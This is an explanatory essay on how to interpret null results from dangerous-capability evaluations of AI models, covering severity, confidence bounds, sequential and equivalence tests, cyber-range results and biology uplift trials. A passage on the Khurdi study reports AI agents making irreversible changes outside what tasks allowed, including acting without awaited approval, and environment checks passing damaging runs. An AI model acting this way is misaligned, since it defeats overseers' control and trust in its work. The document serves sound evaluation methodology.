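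An expert campaign, in which skilled people work with the model for days or months, tests whether people with those skills, tools and hours would succeed, which is closer to the real worry. Its severity is harder to calculate, because a campaign may amount to a single attempt. The teams that wrote reports with Mythos 5.2 are an example. If five teams had worked independently and none had produced a feasible plan, the claim "fewer than half of such teams would succeed" would have a severity of 0.97, and the claim "fewer than one in ten would succeed" would have a severity of 0.41.

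Those figures would apply only to teams working under the same conditions, so they wouldn't show what a team could do with better tools and three months. A longer campaign would partly close that gap, but it would probably yield only one failure and no simple formula for interpreting it. Its organisers would have to estimate how likely a team like theirs would have been to succeed if the model were capable.

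### Why "cannot do it by any method" has no severity

Suppose testers try five methods on a task, every attempt fails, and they claim that the model's success rate is below the threshold *p0* with all five. If the claim is false, the rate is at least *p0* with one or more methods, and in the worst case only with the method they tried least. The severity of the claim is therefore at least 1 − (1 − *p0*)^*m*, where *m* is the smallest number of attempts that any method received. If four methods got 100 attempts each and the fifth got 10, the claim that the rate is below 5% with all five has a guaranteed severity of only 0.40.

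The claim that the model cannot do the task by any method also covers methods that testers never tried. For those methods, *m* is zero and so is the guaranteed severity, however many attempts the other methods received. Testers cannot calculate a higher severity from the alternative hypothesis that "some method, perhaps not yet invented, would work". Mayo and Spanos require a statistical hypothesis to give each possible outcome a probability, and this one does not specify the probability of ten failures with today's scaffold.

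One could average over the possible methods, weighting each by how likely it is to work. But those weights would be a prior, which the account was meant to avoid. The earlier Bayesian calculation relied on weights of this kind to split the 30% prior between detectable and hidden forms of the capability.

Defining capability more carefully does not remove the problem. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account in which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it). A null result is a failure of performance, and the definition does not give the probability that a competent system would have shown its ability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that interpreting a score as a measure of capability always relies on a theory of what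 capability is, which evaluators usually leave implicit. In their experiments, reported performance depended strongly on their modelling assumptions.

Testers can still make progress by replacing "any method" with a list of specific ways their null result could be misleading, and testing each one. In Mayo's account of how Einstein's theory of gravity was confirmed, scientists working after the 1919 eclipse observations ruled out, one by one, numerous rival explanations that would have saved Newton's theory. In a capability test, rival explanations for a model's failure include a broken tool, a badly worded prompt, too few steps and a missing manual.

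Rubin reports an objection from Bandyopadhyay and colleagues to this piecemeal approach. The probability that several claims are all true can only fall as claims are added, so a theory seems to become less probable as more of its parts pass their tests. This rule holds for probabilities but not for severity. By the calculation for five methods, adding a sixth with 100 attempts and no successes widens the claim without changing the severity for the whole list.

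### Severity beside the Bayesian reading

Both accounts depend on the chance of detection, but they use it differently. For a model whose success rate is exactly *p*, the severity of a clean run equals the sensitivity *q*, and the likelihood ratio against a model that never succeeds is 1 − *q*.

A Bayesian who starts out treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely will think, after ten failures in ten attempts, that there is a 91% chance the rate is below 20% and a 43% chance it is below 5%. These are close to the severities for the same two claims, 0.89 and 0.40. A Bayesian who instead starts with a 50% chance that the model never succeeds, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all the rates, will be 95% sure after the same ten failures that the rate is below 5%. The severity for that claim is still 0.40, because the different starting opinion did not make the test any better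 at detecting the ability.

Severity measures only how thoroughly the test looked for the capability, so it isn't enough to decide whether to release the model. That decision also depends on how likely the model was to have the capability before the test, and on how bad it would be to be wrong.

### When testers stop, and what they report

The accounts also differ over whether it matters how testers got a null result. Suppose that whenever a model succeeds, the testers blame a fault in the scaffold and restart the count. They stop after ten failures in a row and report "0 of 10". A model with a 20% success rate needs about 42 attempts, on average, to produce ten failures in a row, and any model that sometimes fails will eventually do so. Because this procedure was certain to end in "0 of 10", the result's severity for the claim that the success rate is below 20% is 0 instead of 0.89.

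Milder selection reduces severity less. If testers run five batches of ten attempts and report only the one with the fewest successes, a model with a 20% success rate will have at least one batch with no successes 43% of the time, so the severity falls to 0.57. A Bayesian who knew about the other four batches would make a similar correction, because the evidence would then be that at least one of five batches had no successes. A reader who sees only the reported batch cannot make either correction.

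Severity and the likelihood ratio can disagree even when testers report every attempt. Suppose testers check the score after ten attempts. If the model has succeeded at most once, they stop and call it safe. Otherwise they run ten more and call it safe if it has succeeded at most twice in 20. Under this plan, a model with a 20% success rate is called safe 41% of the time, compared with 21% if the testers always run all 20 attempts. If the model succeeds twice in 20 attempts, the claim that its success rate is below 20% therefore has a severity of 0.59 under this plan and 0.79 under the fixed plan. The likelihood ratio between a 20% rate and a 5% rate is 0.73 under both, because the plans differ only over results that did not occur.

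Testers may also stop improving the elicitation once a score looks safe. Suppose each round of scaffold-building has a 30% chance of revealing the capability in a capable model. Five rounds would give a severity of 0.83, but testers who planned five and quit after the first null result have a severity of 0.30. Here the result is weaker evidence on both accounts, because the later rounds never took place. The likelihood ratio is 0.70 instead of 0.17.

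Preregistration, or publishing the plan in advance, would let readers compare what testers intended with what they did. Rubin doubts that it helps much if the plan allows deviations, because nobody knows how often testers would deviate, so the procedure's error rate is unknown. Testers deviate often during elicitation because they change the scaffold when they see how the model fails. They can set a rule for when to stop more easily than they can plan the elicitation itself in advance.

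### The dispute over where severity belongs

Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, which says that an experiment bears on a hypothesis only through the probabilities that the competing hypotheses assign to the observed data. Howson and Urbach, whom Mayo quotes in the 2004 chapter, wrote that how someone came to accept the evidence is "simply irrelevant" to the theory of support. Under the likelihood principle, severity has no place in judging the data, because it depends on results that could have occurred but did not.

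van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, defend the principle but agree with Popper that severe tests matter. They put severity into the design of the experiment and the choice of hypotheses. Their measure of evidence is the Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio that averages over all the values a vague hypothesis allows. A hypothesis with specific predictions can earn strong support or fail badly, whereas one that fits almost any data can do neither. In their invented trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress, a specific hypothesis gets more support from four patients per treatment (a Bayes factor of 4.37) than a vague one gets from 20 (3.89).

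Before collecting data, Bayesians would also calculate how often the design will give a misleading or inconclusive result. If a real effect is of moderate size, one comparison of two groups of 36 people gives misleading support for "no effect" 9.6% of the time and an inconclusive result 55.1% of the time. With 190 people in each group, the figures fall to 0.2% and 1%. For a capability with a threshold rate of 1%, the same kind of calculation would show that ten failed attempts could not settle the question, because they favour "never succeeds" over "succeeds 1% of the time" by a factor of only 1.1.

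Van Dongen and colleagues mainly criticize Mayo's severity measure for ignoring the rival hypotheses. In one of her examples, a plant discharges water that is normally at 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency. A sample averages 152, with a standard error of 1, so the claim that the true temperature is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16. Van Dongen and colleagues change the normal temperature to 100. The severity is still 0.16, even though the plant now clearly needs urgent action, so they conclude that the measure leaves out the context that makes evidence matter.

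Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, replies that a procedure that infers "above 153" from a sample like this one would be wrong 84% of the time if the temperature were 153. A reading 50 standard errors above normal would make her suspect the thermometer, and at most it would refute the claim that 100 was normal. She treats what to do about the water as a separate question. She seems right about the inference, but the example shows that it does little to settle what to do. "No higher than 153" has a severity of 0.84, which would be poor reassurance when a river full of fish is at risk, and a null result with the same severity may be no more reassuring about a weapon.

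Mayo's stronger argument is that a claim can beat a badly chosen rival without having survived a serious test. After ten failures, the hypothesis that the model never succeeds has a Bayes factor of 11 over a rival that spreads its prior probability evenly across all success rates, and a conventional scale calls that "strong evidence". But most of that prior probability is on rates like 40% or 70%, which the ten failures have made very unlikely. Little of it is on the small rates that matter, and the severity of "below 1%" is only 0.10. Van Dongen and colleagues could answer that a competent Bayesian would have picked a specific rival near the threshold, as their own method recommends. Mayo's point is that people can report a Bayes factor without doing so.

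She makes the same complaint about Bayesians' design calculations. Under the likelihood principle, the chance of misleading evidence is irrelevant once the data are in, so they cannot also require that chance to be low before they count a result as evidence. She proposes that Bayesians report how severely the claim has been tested alongside the Bayes factor, even if only in words. For a null result, that would mean stating the success rate, methods and stopping rule to which the severity applies. A Bayesian who knew that a developer had published only some of its runs would want the same information.

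## How many failures are needed before a success rate can be called low?

Suppose testers fix their procedure and number of attempts in advance and report every run, and the model fails all ten attempts. To compare this result with the threshold rate *p0*, they need to know the highest success rate the model could plausibly still have.

### The rule of three

As in the severity calculation, a model with success rate *p* fails *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians conventionally rule out a rate if it would have produced so clean a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that they cannot rule out satisfies

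(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After ten failures in ten attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 25.9%. The claim that the true rate is below 25.9% has a severity of 0.95. A model that succeeds one time in four has a 5.6% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures are not quite enough to rule out that rate at 95% confidence.

Taking logarithms turns the equation into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. The right side is almost exactly −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assembling evidence on the harms of treatments, recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients. In smaller samples, the rule overstates the bound.

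| Failures in a row | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At 95% confidence, testers need 59 failures to conclude that the success rate is below 5% and 299 to conclude that it is below 1%. Showing that the rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many failures. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that the exact formula, unlike the rule of three, also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, ten failures rule out only rates above about 37%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes 459.

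Like severity, the 95% is not the probability that this model's rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting answers. For example, after ten failures and no successes, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives a 90% chance that the model will succeed at least once in the next 100 attempts. Jeffreys' prior, another standard "neutral" choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100% and gives a 70% chance.

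The same paper warns that an upper bound adopted out of caution can backfire when someone uses it in a further calculation. If a developer ranks risks by their upper bounds, a capability tested ten times will place higher than one tested 300 times, even if everything else known about the model suggests the first is far beyond its ability.

### Why a 1% success rate matters

A model that succeeds in 1% of runs will fail ten times in ten runs about 90% of the time. An attacker who runs it 100 times will succeed at least once about 63% of the time, and one who runs it 300 times will do so about 95% of the time.

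Testers need to make many more attempts than an attacker would. Suppose they want 95% confidence that an attacker who makes *N* attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once. They can treat each batch of *N* attempts as a single trial with a threshold of 5%, and the table shows that they need about 59 batches without a success. In single attempts, that is about 58.4 × *N* failures and no successes, or roughly 5,800 failures for an attacker who makes 100 attempts.

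The calculation assumes that a failed attempt does the attacker little harm and that the attacker can recognise a success. Both assumptions are plausible for some cyberattacks, since the attacker can see at once when a program has broken into a server. But a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make later attempts harder. In biology, a success rate of one in 100 is much less useful, because somebody with 100 plans for making a pathogen would need laboratory work to find the one that is sound.

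Kaur tabulates how often a set of prompts would produce no harmful outputs even though the true rate of harmful outputs per prompt is one the testers wanted to rule out. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification.

| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
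| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The 520-prompt column matches AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, and the 2,100-prompt column matches the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed. A clean run on AdvBench, meaning one with no harmful outputs, is good evidence against a true rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would almost never have a clean run. A model with a rate of 0.1% would have one more often than not. A clean run still supports the claim that the rate is below 0.57%, and Kaur argues that developers should publish that bound instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs.

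Prompts cost little enough that testers can send thousands, but a long autonomous task may use 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per run. At that rate, 299 runs would use nearly 30 billion tokens, and testers usually make five or ten attempts at such tasks.

### The simulated attack that succeeded three times in ten

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt.

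If the true success rate were 30%, three attempts would all fail 34% of the time, five would all fail 17% of the time, and ten would all fail only 3% of the time. AISI had given several earlier models just five attempts at the full budget of 100 million tokens, and none of them finished. From the pass-or-fail scores alone, a 30% success rate is still possible for any of them.

The step counts make that less likely. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over ten attempts, which suggests it was some way from finishing. For long tasks, recording how far each attempt got can make a small number of failures more informative, because a count of complete successes leaves this out. The record is still a rough guide, since a model may get through 30 steps easily and be unable to do the thirty-first.

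The 30% is uncertain, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, all ten attempts would have failed about half the time, and AISI would then have reported that no model could complete the attack.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, the newer checkpoint would have got six or more of them 18% of the time. AISI had other results showing that the newer checkpoint was stronger, but these 20 attempts alone would not have been enough to establish it.

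### Testing the claim "below *p0*"

Testers can turn the upper bound into a test with a definite result. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) uses a one-sided hypothesis test for the claim that a capability is absent. The null hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at or above a threshold, *p0*. Testers may claim that the rate is below *p0* only if they see so few successes that a model at the threshold would produce that few or fewer at most 5% of the time.

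This reverses the burden of proof in Ms Rosy's test. The dangerous hypothesis stands until the data reject it, so testers can no longer get a reassuring answer by doing little testing.

With *p0* at 5%, testers can reject that hypothesis after 0 successes in 59 attempts. They can also allow some successes if they make more attempts, for example up to 1 in 93 or up to 4 in 181. These plans have the same 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold, but they differ in power, which here means the probability of clearing a model whose true rate really is below *p0*. Plotting that probability against the true rate gives the test's power curve. A few points on two such curves are:

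| True success rate | Cleared by 0 successes in 59 | Cleared by at most 4 successes in 181 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 55% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 70% |
| 5% (the threshold) | 5% | 5% |

A model with a success rate of 1%, a fifth of the threshold, fails the smaller test almost half the time. The developer may then be tempted to explain away the one success and start again, which invalidates the test's guarantee. The larger test takes three times as many attempts, but a model can pass it despite occasional successes.

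Ten attempts are too few to conclude that the capability is absent at this threshold, because even if all ten fail, we cannot reject the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. The test therefore has zero power, even for a model that could never do the task.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply. How damaging this is depends on those thresholds. Ten failures are enough to support "below 30%", so a developer who thinks a model is dangerous only if it helps attackers reliably could defend a test that looks far too small to someone worried about one success in 100. The developer can settle which argument is relevant by stating *p0* before the test.

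Comparing two models' success rates takes even more trials than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that if a new model halves a harm rate of 1%, AdvBench has only a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement, and that an 80% chance would take about 3,679 prompts per model. The same problem affects a developer who reports no significant increase in risk over the previous model. It is worse in experiments on human volunteers, because recruiting people is harder than writing prompts.

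### Stopping early without cheating

Testers who check the score as they go and stop when it looks good are more likely to clear a dangerous model, as the calculation for severity showed. A sequential test accounts for repeated checks in its error rates, so testers can check after every attempt. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s.

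Testers choose two rates, say the 5% threshold and a lower rate of 1%, and keep a running likelihood ratio in favour of the lower one. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. Testers stop and declare the rate low if the ratio reaches 19, or stop without declaring it low if the ratio falls to 1/19. These limits keep the chance of calling a 5% rate low, and the chance of failing to call a 1% rate low, to about 5% each.

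A model that never succeeds passes after 72 attempts. One success adds about 39 to the number of failures needed to pass, and a model that succeeds twice in its first eight attempts fails. A model with a true rate of 1% needs about 107 attempts on average, roughly 40% fewer than the 181 needed by the fixed plan with similar error rates. This matches the largest average reduction that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report for models that lack the capability.

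The saving is useful when each run is expensive, but testers still need more than ten attempts. The guarantee holds only if they don't change the procedure between attempts, so improving the scaffold after attempt 40, for example, means starting a new test.

### Testing many capabilities at once

Developers usually test for many capabilities. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold for ten of them and the tests are independent. Each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, so the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

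Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections for testing several capabilities at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, the permitted error for each test falls from 5% to 0.5%. The number of attempts that must all fail then rises from 59 to 104 to show a success rate below 5%, and from 299 to 528 to show one below 1%.

Simes's correction is more lenient. For each of *m* capabilities, testers calculate the probability of seeing so few successes if the model were at the threshold. They rank these probabilities from smallest to largest and compare the *i*-th with *i* × 0.05/*m*. Only one needs to be at or below its limit for the test to pass. On its own, passing shows only that the model is below the threshold for at least one capability, which is much less than a release decision usually requires.

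A developer can avoid correcting for the number of capabilities by making a single claim, that the model is below the threshold on all ten, and requiring the model to pass every test at the ordinary 5% level. A model above the threshold on even one capability has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The corrections matter when a developer clears the capabilities one by one, for instance by reporting that a model reached the threshold in cyber operations but fell short in nine other areas.

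### What counts as one attempt

In every formula above, *n* is the number of independent trials. Testers can repeat several different things, and if every trial fails, the claim this supports depends on what they repeated.

| What the testers repeat | What the upper bound describes |
|---|---|
| Runs of one task | How often the model succeeds at that task |
| Different tasks of one kind, once each | How often it succeeds at tasks of that kind |
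| Responses to one prompt | How often that prompt works |
| Different prompts | The share of such prompts that work |
| Whole campaigns | The share of such teams that succeed |

Kaur thinks the most likely way to misuse the arithmetic in the evaluator's favour is to confuse the last two rows. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. For 100 trials, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3% on the success rate, but the bound from one failed campaign is 95%. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Even then, the two campaigns may fail for the same reason.

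Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, shows why it also matters whether one counts prompts or responses. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all. For four of the prompts, the model produced a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that elicit such a response. Users receive individual responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones, so nobody can calculate the rate that users would face.

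Different prompts may not be independent either. Test authors often write a few templates and paraphrase each one many times, and if a model refuses one paraphrase, it will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family, and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike the results within a family are, with 0 meaning no more alike than results from different families and 1 meaning identical. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In Kaur's example, families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is only about 29% of the number of prompts.

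For 500 prompts in 20 such families, the effective sample size is 147. If none of the prompts succeeds, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the success rate using 500, and 2% using 147. Kaur warns that substituting the effective sample size is only a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from family to family. In this example, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%, so the substitution makes the bound too high, while ignoring the families makes it half as large as it should be.

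Testers who want to generalise to other tasks need to test a model on more tasks, because repeating the same ones mainly improves the estimate for those tasks. AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. If a model failed all six, testers could conclude only that it fails at more than about 61% of such tasks, and running each one 50 times would barely strengthen that conclusion.

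### A single clean run

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how often a single run misses a real problem. The study tested nine models as AI agents, which act through software tools, on 20 office tasks such as managing customer cases and IT changes, for a total of 2,128 runs. It defined damage as an irreversible change outside what the task allowed. After each run, a program checked for damage by comparing the whole database with its state at the start, so the verdict did not depend on the agent's own account.

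Every model had at least one run of each task in which it caused no damage. In the main set, 13 pairings of a model and a task produced damage, and a single run of one of these pairings caused no damage 80% of the time on average. For five pairings from models held back for confirmation, the figure was 57.5%, but Khurdi had set a minimum of eight pairings in advance and so does not count this as confirmation.

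Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage in 5 of its 32 runs on one task that required it to wait for approval before making a change. At that rate, an auditor who ran the task four times would have a slightly better than even chance of seeing no damage, and would need about 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

The 80% figure can't be used to estimate how often capability tests miss, because damage is not a dangerous capability and Khurdi deliberately wrote tasks on which it would be common but not certain. The study does show that a model's behaviour on a fixed task can vary widely between runs. If testers try each task once and report zero successes, that result may be due to chance even if the test has no other flaws.

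### Why more attempts cannot widen the claim

A count of zero successes also depends on the scoring. On the approval task, the three held-back models caused damage in 20 runs, but the test environment's built-in checks passed 18 of them because those checks looked only at the parts of the database that the goal mentioned. If a scorer notices only one real success in ten, 100 attempts with no recorded success put the true rate below about 30%, not 3%. More attempts with the same scorer lower both bounds, but the correct one stays ten times higher than the one testers will report if they don't know about the fault.

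The bound also applies only to the kinds of prompt or task that the testers drew from. Kaur proves this with a model that produces harmful output only in response to some unusual kind of request, which almost never appears in the test set but makes up most of what attackers send. The model can pass a test of any size and still fail almost every time in use. To apply the bound to real use, testers need an argument that connects the test requests to the ones attackers send. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when results from some environments can certify a model across a whole family of them, and find that the number of tests required depends on a mathematical measure of how much the environments differ.

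The bound on the success rate applies only to the procedure tested, so Barnett and Thiergart's objection about elicitation holds equally for 10 failures and for 10,000. More attempts with the same prompts, tools and token budget make testers surer of how often that combination succeeds, but don't show how well a better one would do.

No number of failures by one version of a model can rule out success by a later version, either. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. The following month, the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

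## What do human trials that found no significant uplift show?

The failures discussed so far came from models working alone. But many of the feared harms, especially in biology, would come from a person using a model as an adviser, and the model's own score does not measure how much that person gains. Uplift studies measure this gain directly. Researchers randomly assign people to a group that can use a model or a control group that cannot, give both groups the same task, and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the model.

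Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a standard measure, the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. They also recommend testing the model alone, to distinguish real collaboration from people simply passing on the model's output. In these studies, a model counts as capable if it raises the success rate of a stated kind of person by at least a stated factor.

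### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

Most uplift studies test the hypothesis that the model makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A higher p-value means the data are compatible with no effect. In a small study, the data may be equally compatible with a large effect, because chance alone can produce large differences between small groups.

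The medical statisticians Altman and Bland made the classic statement of this point in their 1995 note *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. They objected to calling a trial "negative" when it was merely too small to find a difference. The title is not true as a general rule, as Stephens's example of bear tracks in the snow showed, but it is good advice for readers of small trials. Many researchers still ignore it. About half of research papers and conference presentations treat a p-value above 0.05 as showing no effect, according to the University of Oxford's announcement of a paper on the subject in *PNAS*.

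A non-significant result does count for something, though, and statistical power determines how much, as sensitivity does in a test of the model alone.

### The trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the making of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The team used harmless materials, including a virus that does not cause disease.

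The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group, and nobody was taught the laboratory tasks. Participants got a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, and could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

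The main measure (primary endpoint), chosen before the trial, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. These were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA into two specified rings (molecular cloning), and producing the virus. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The table gives the same comparison for each task.

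| Task | Success rate with models ÷ rate without | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 | 0.76 |
| Using a pipette accurately | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 | 0.75 |
| Producing the virus | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 | 0.29 |

None of these differences is significant, but most favour the models. The clearest difference is in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a p-value of 0.025. That result is weaker than it looks, because excluding dropouts can undo the balance created by random assignment, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

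Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the model group than in the comparison group. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, since a person who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. It does suggest that the models helped people get started. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the group that ran the trial, describes the results as a positive trend that is not statistically significant.

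The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. Pooling makes better use of scarce data, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It also mixes easy tasks such as pipetting with the hard sequence that motivated the trial, so the estimate may not hold for producing a virus from start to finish.

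### What the trial could have detected

The team planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks. At those rates, a trial of 150 people would have had a 90% chance of finding a significant result. In a companion forecasting study, subject experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish. The tasks turned out to be much harder. Only nine people finished them, and a trial with so few successes can detect only large effects.

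Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to 12.3%. The test they used, Fisher's exact test, has about 29% power to detect a full doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%. This is lower even though the effect is slightly larger, because Fisher's exact test is conservative when successes are few. The approximate test they had first planned to use would give about 39%.

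| If models multiplied the success rate by | Success rate with models | Chance of a significant result | Chance that the model group gets four or fewer of nine successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.2% | 29% | 14% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 73% | 5% |
| 5 | 32.9% | 99% | 1% |

The last column uses the actual result, in which nine people finished, four of them in the model group. If models made no difference, each success would be about equally likely to come from either group. If models doubled the success rate, each success would have about a 67% chance of coming from the model group, but there would still be a 14% chance that four or fewer of the nine came from it. The trial therefore gives good evidence against a fivefold effect and fairly good evidence against a tripling, but it cannot exclude a doubling.

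The result does make a doubling less likely. The split of four to five is about 2.5 times more probable if models make no difference than if they double the rate. Someone who initially gave a doubling a 30% chance and no effect a 70% chance should lower the chance of a doubling to about 15%. Someone told only that the difference was not significant should lower it to about 24%, because that summary omits the direction of the difference.

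A trial with 95% power to detect a doubling from 6.6% would need roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Active Site had. Making the tasks easier would raise the baseline and reduce the number needed, but the results would be weaker evidence about the hard tasks that people worry about.

### The RAND and OpenAI studies

Two studies from January 2024 shaped the early debate, and neither found significant uplift. Both tested planning and research, without laboratory work. In one, a red-team exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, 15 teams planned biological attacks. Vaccaro and colleagues report a ratio of 0.94 in the plans' viability scores. With only four to six teams in each condition, such a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about twice the typical spread between teams.

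OpenAI split 100 people into four groups of 25 and gave them research tasks related to creating a biological threat, to test whether access to GPT-4 helped. OpenAI described the uplift as mild and too small to be conclusive. Critics objected to how the study corrected for multiple comparisons.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it harder for an uplift study to find a danger, which is the opposite of the effect described for tests of a model alone. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start from the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, so a stricter standard makes it harder to conclude that the model is safe, whereas an uplift study usually starts from the hypothesis that the model does not help. With 25 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of the spread between individuals). With a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons,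 the difference has to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the study to have the same chance of detecting it.

Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections for multiple comparisons can hide real risks, and recommend publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values, with effect sizes and intervals. This seems right for a safety study, where missing a real effect usually does more harm than a false alarm. But without any correction, a study with ten outcomes and no real effect would often report at least one as significant.

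The label "not significant" may mean little. Vaccaro and colleagues' list of published studies includes two Anthropic trials that tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. One found a significant ratio of 2.1, and the other found a ratio of 1.5 that was not significant. Both estimates suggest that the model helped, but a reader who compared only the labels would think the trials contradicted each other.

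### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Researchers who want to claim that a model gives no meaningful uplift need a test designed for that claim. In equivalence testing, they first choose the smallest effect that would matter and use it to set an upper and a lower limit. They then usually run two one-sided tests (TOST), one of the hypothesis that the effect is at or above the upper limit and the other of the hypothesis that it is at or below the lower limit. If the data reject both hypotheses, the researchers may conclude that the effect lies between the limits. If the study is small or noisy, the data will usually fail to reject at least one, and the result is inconclusive.

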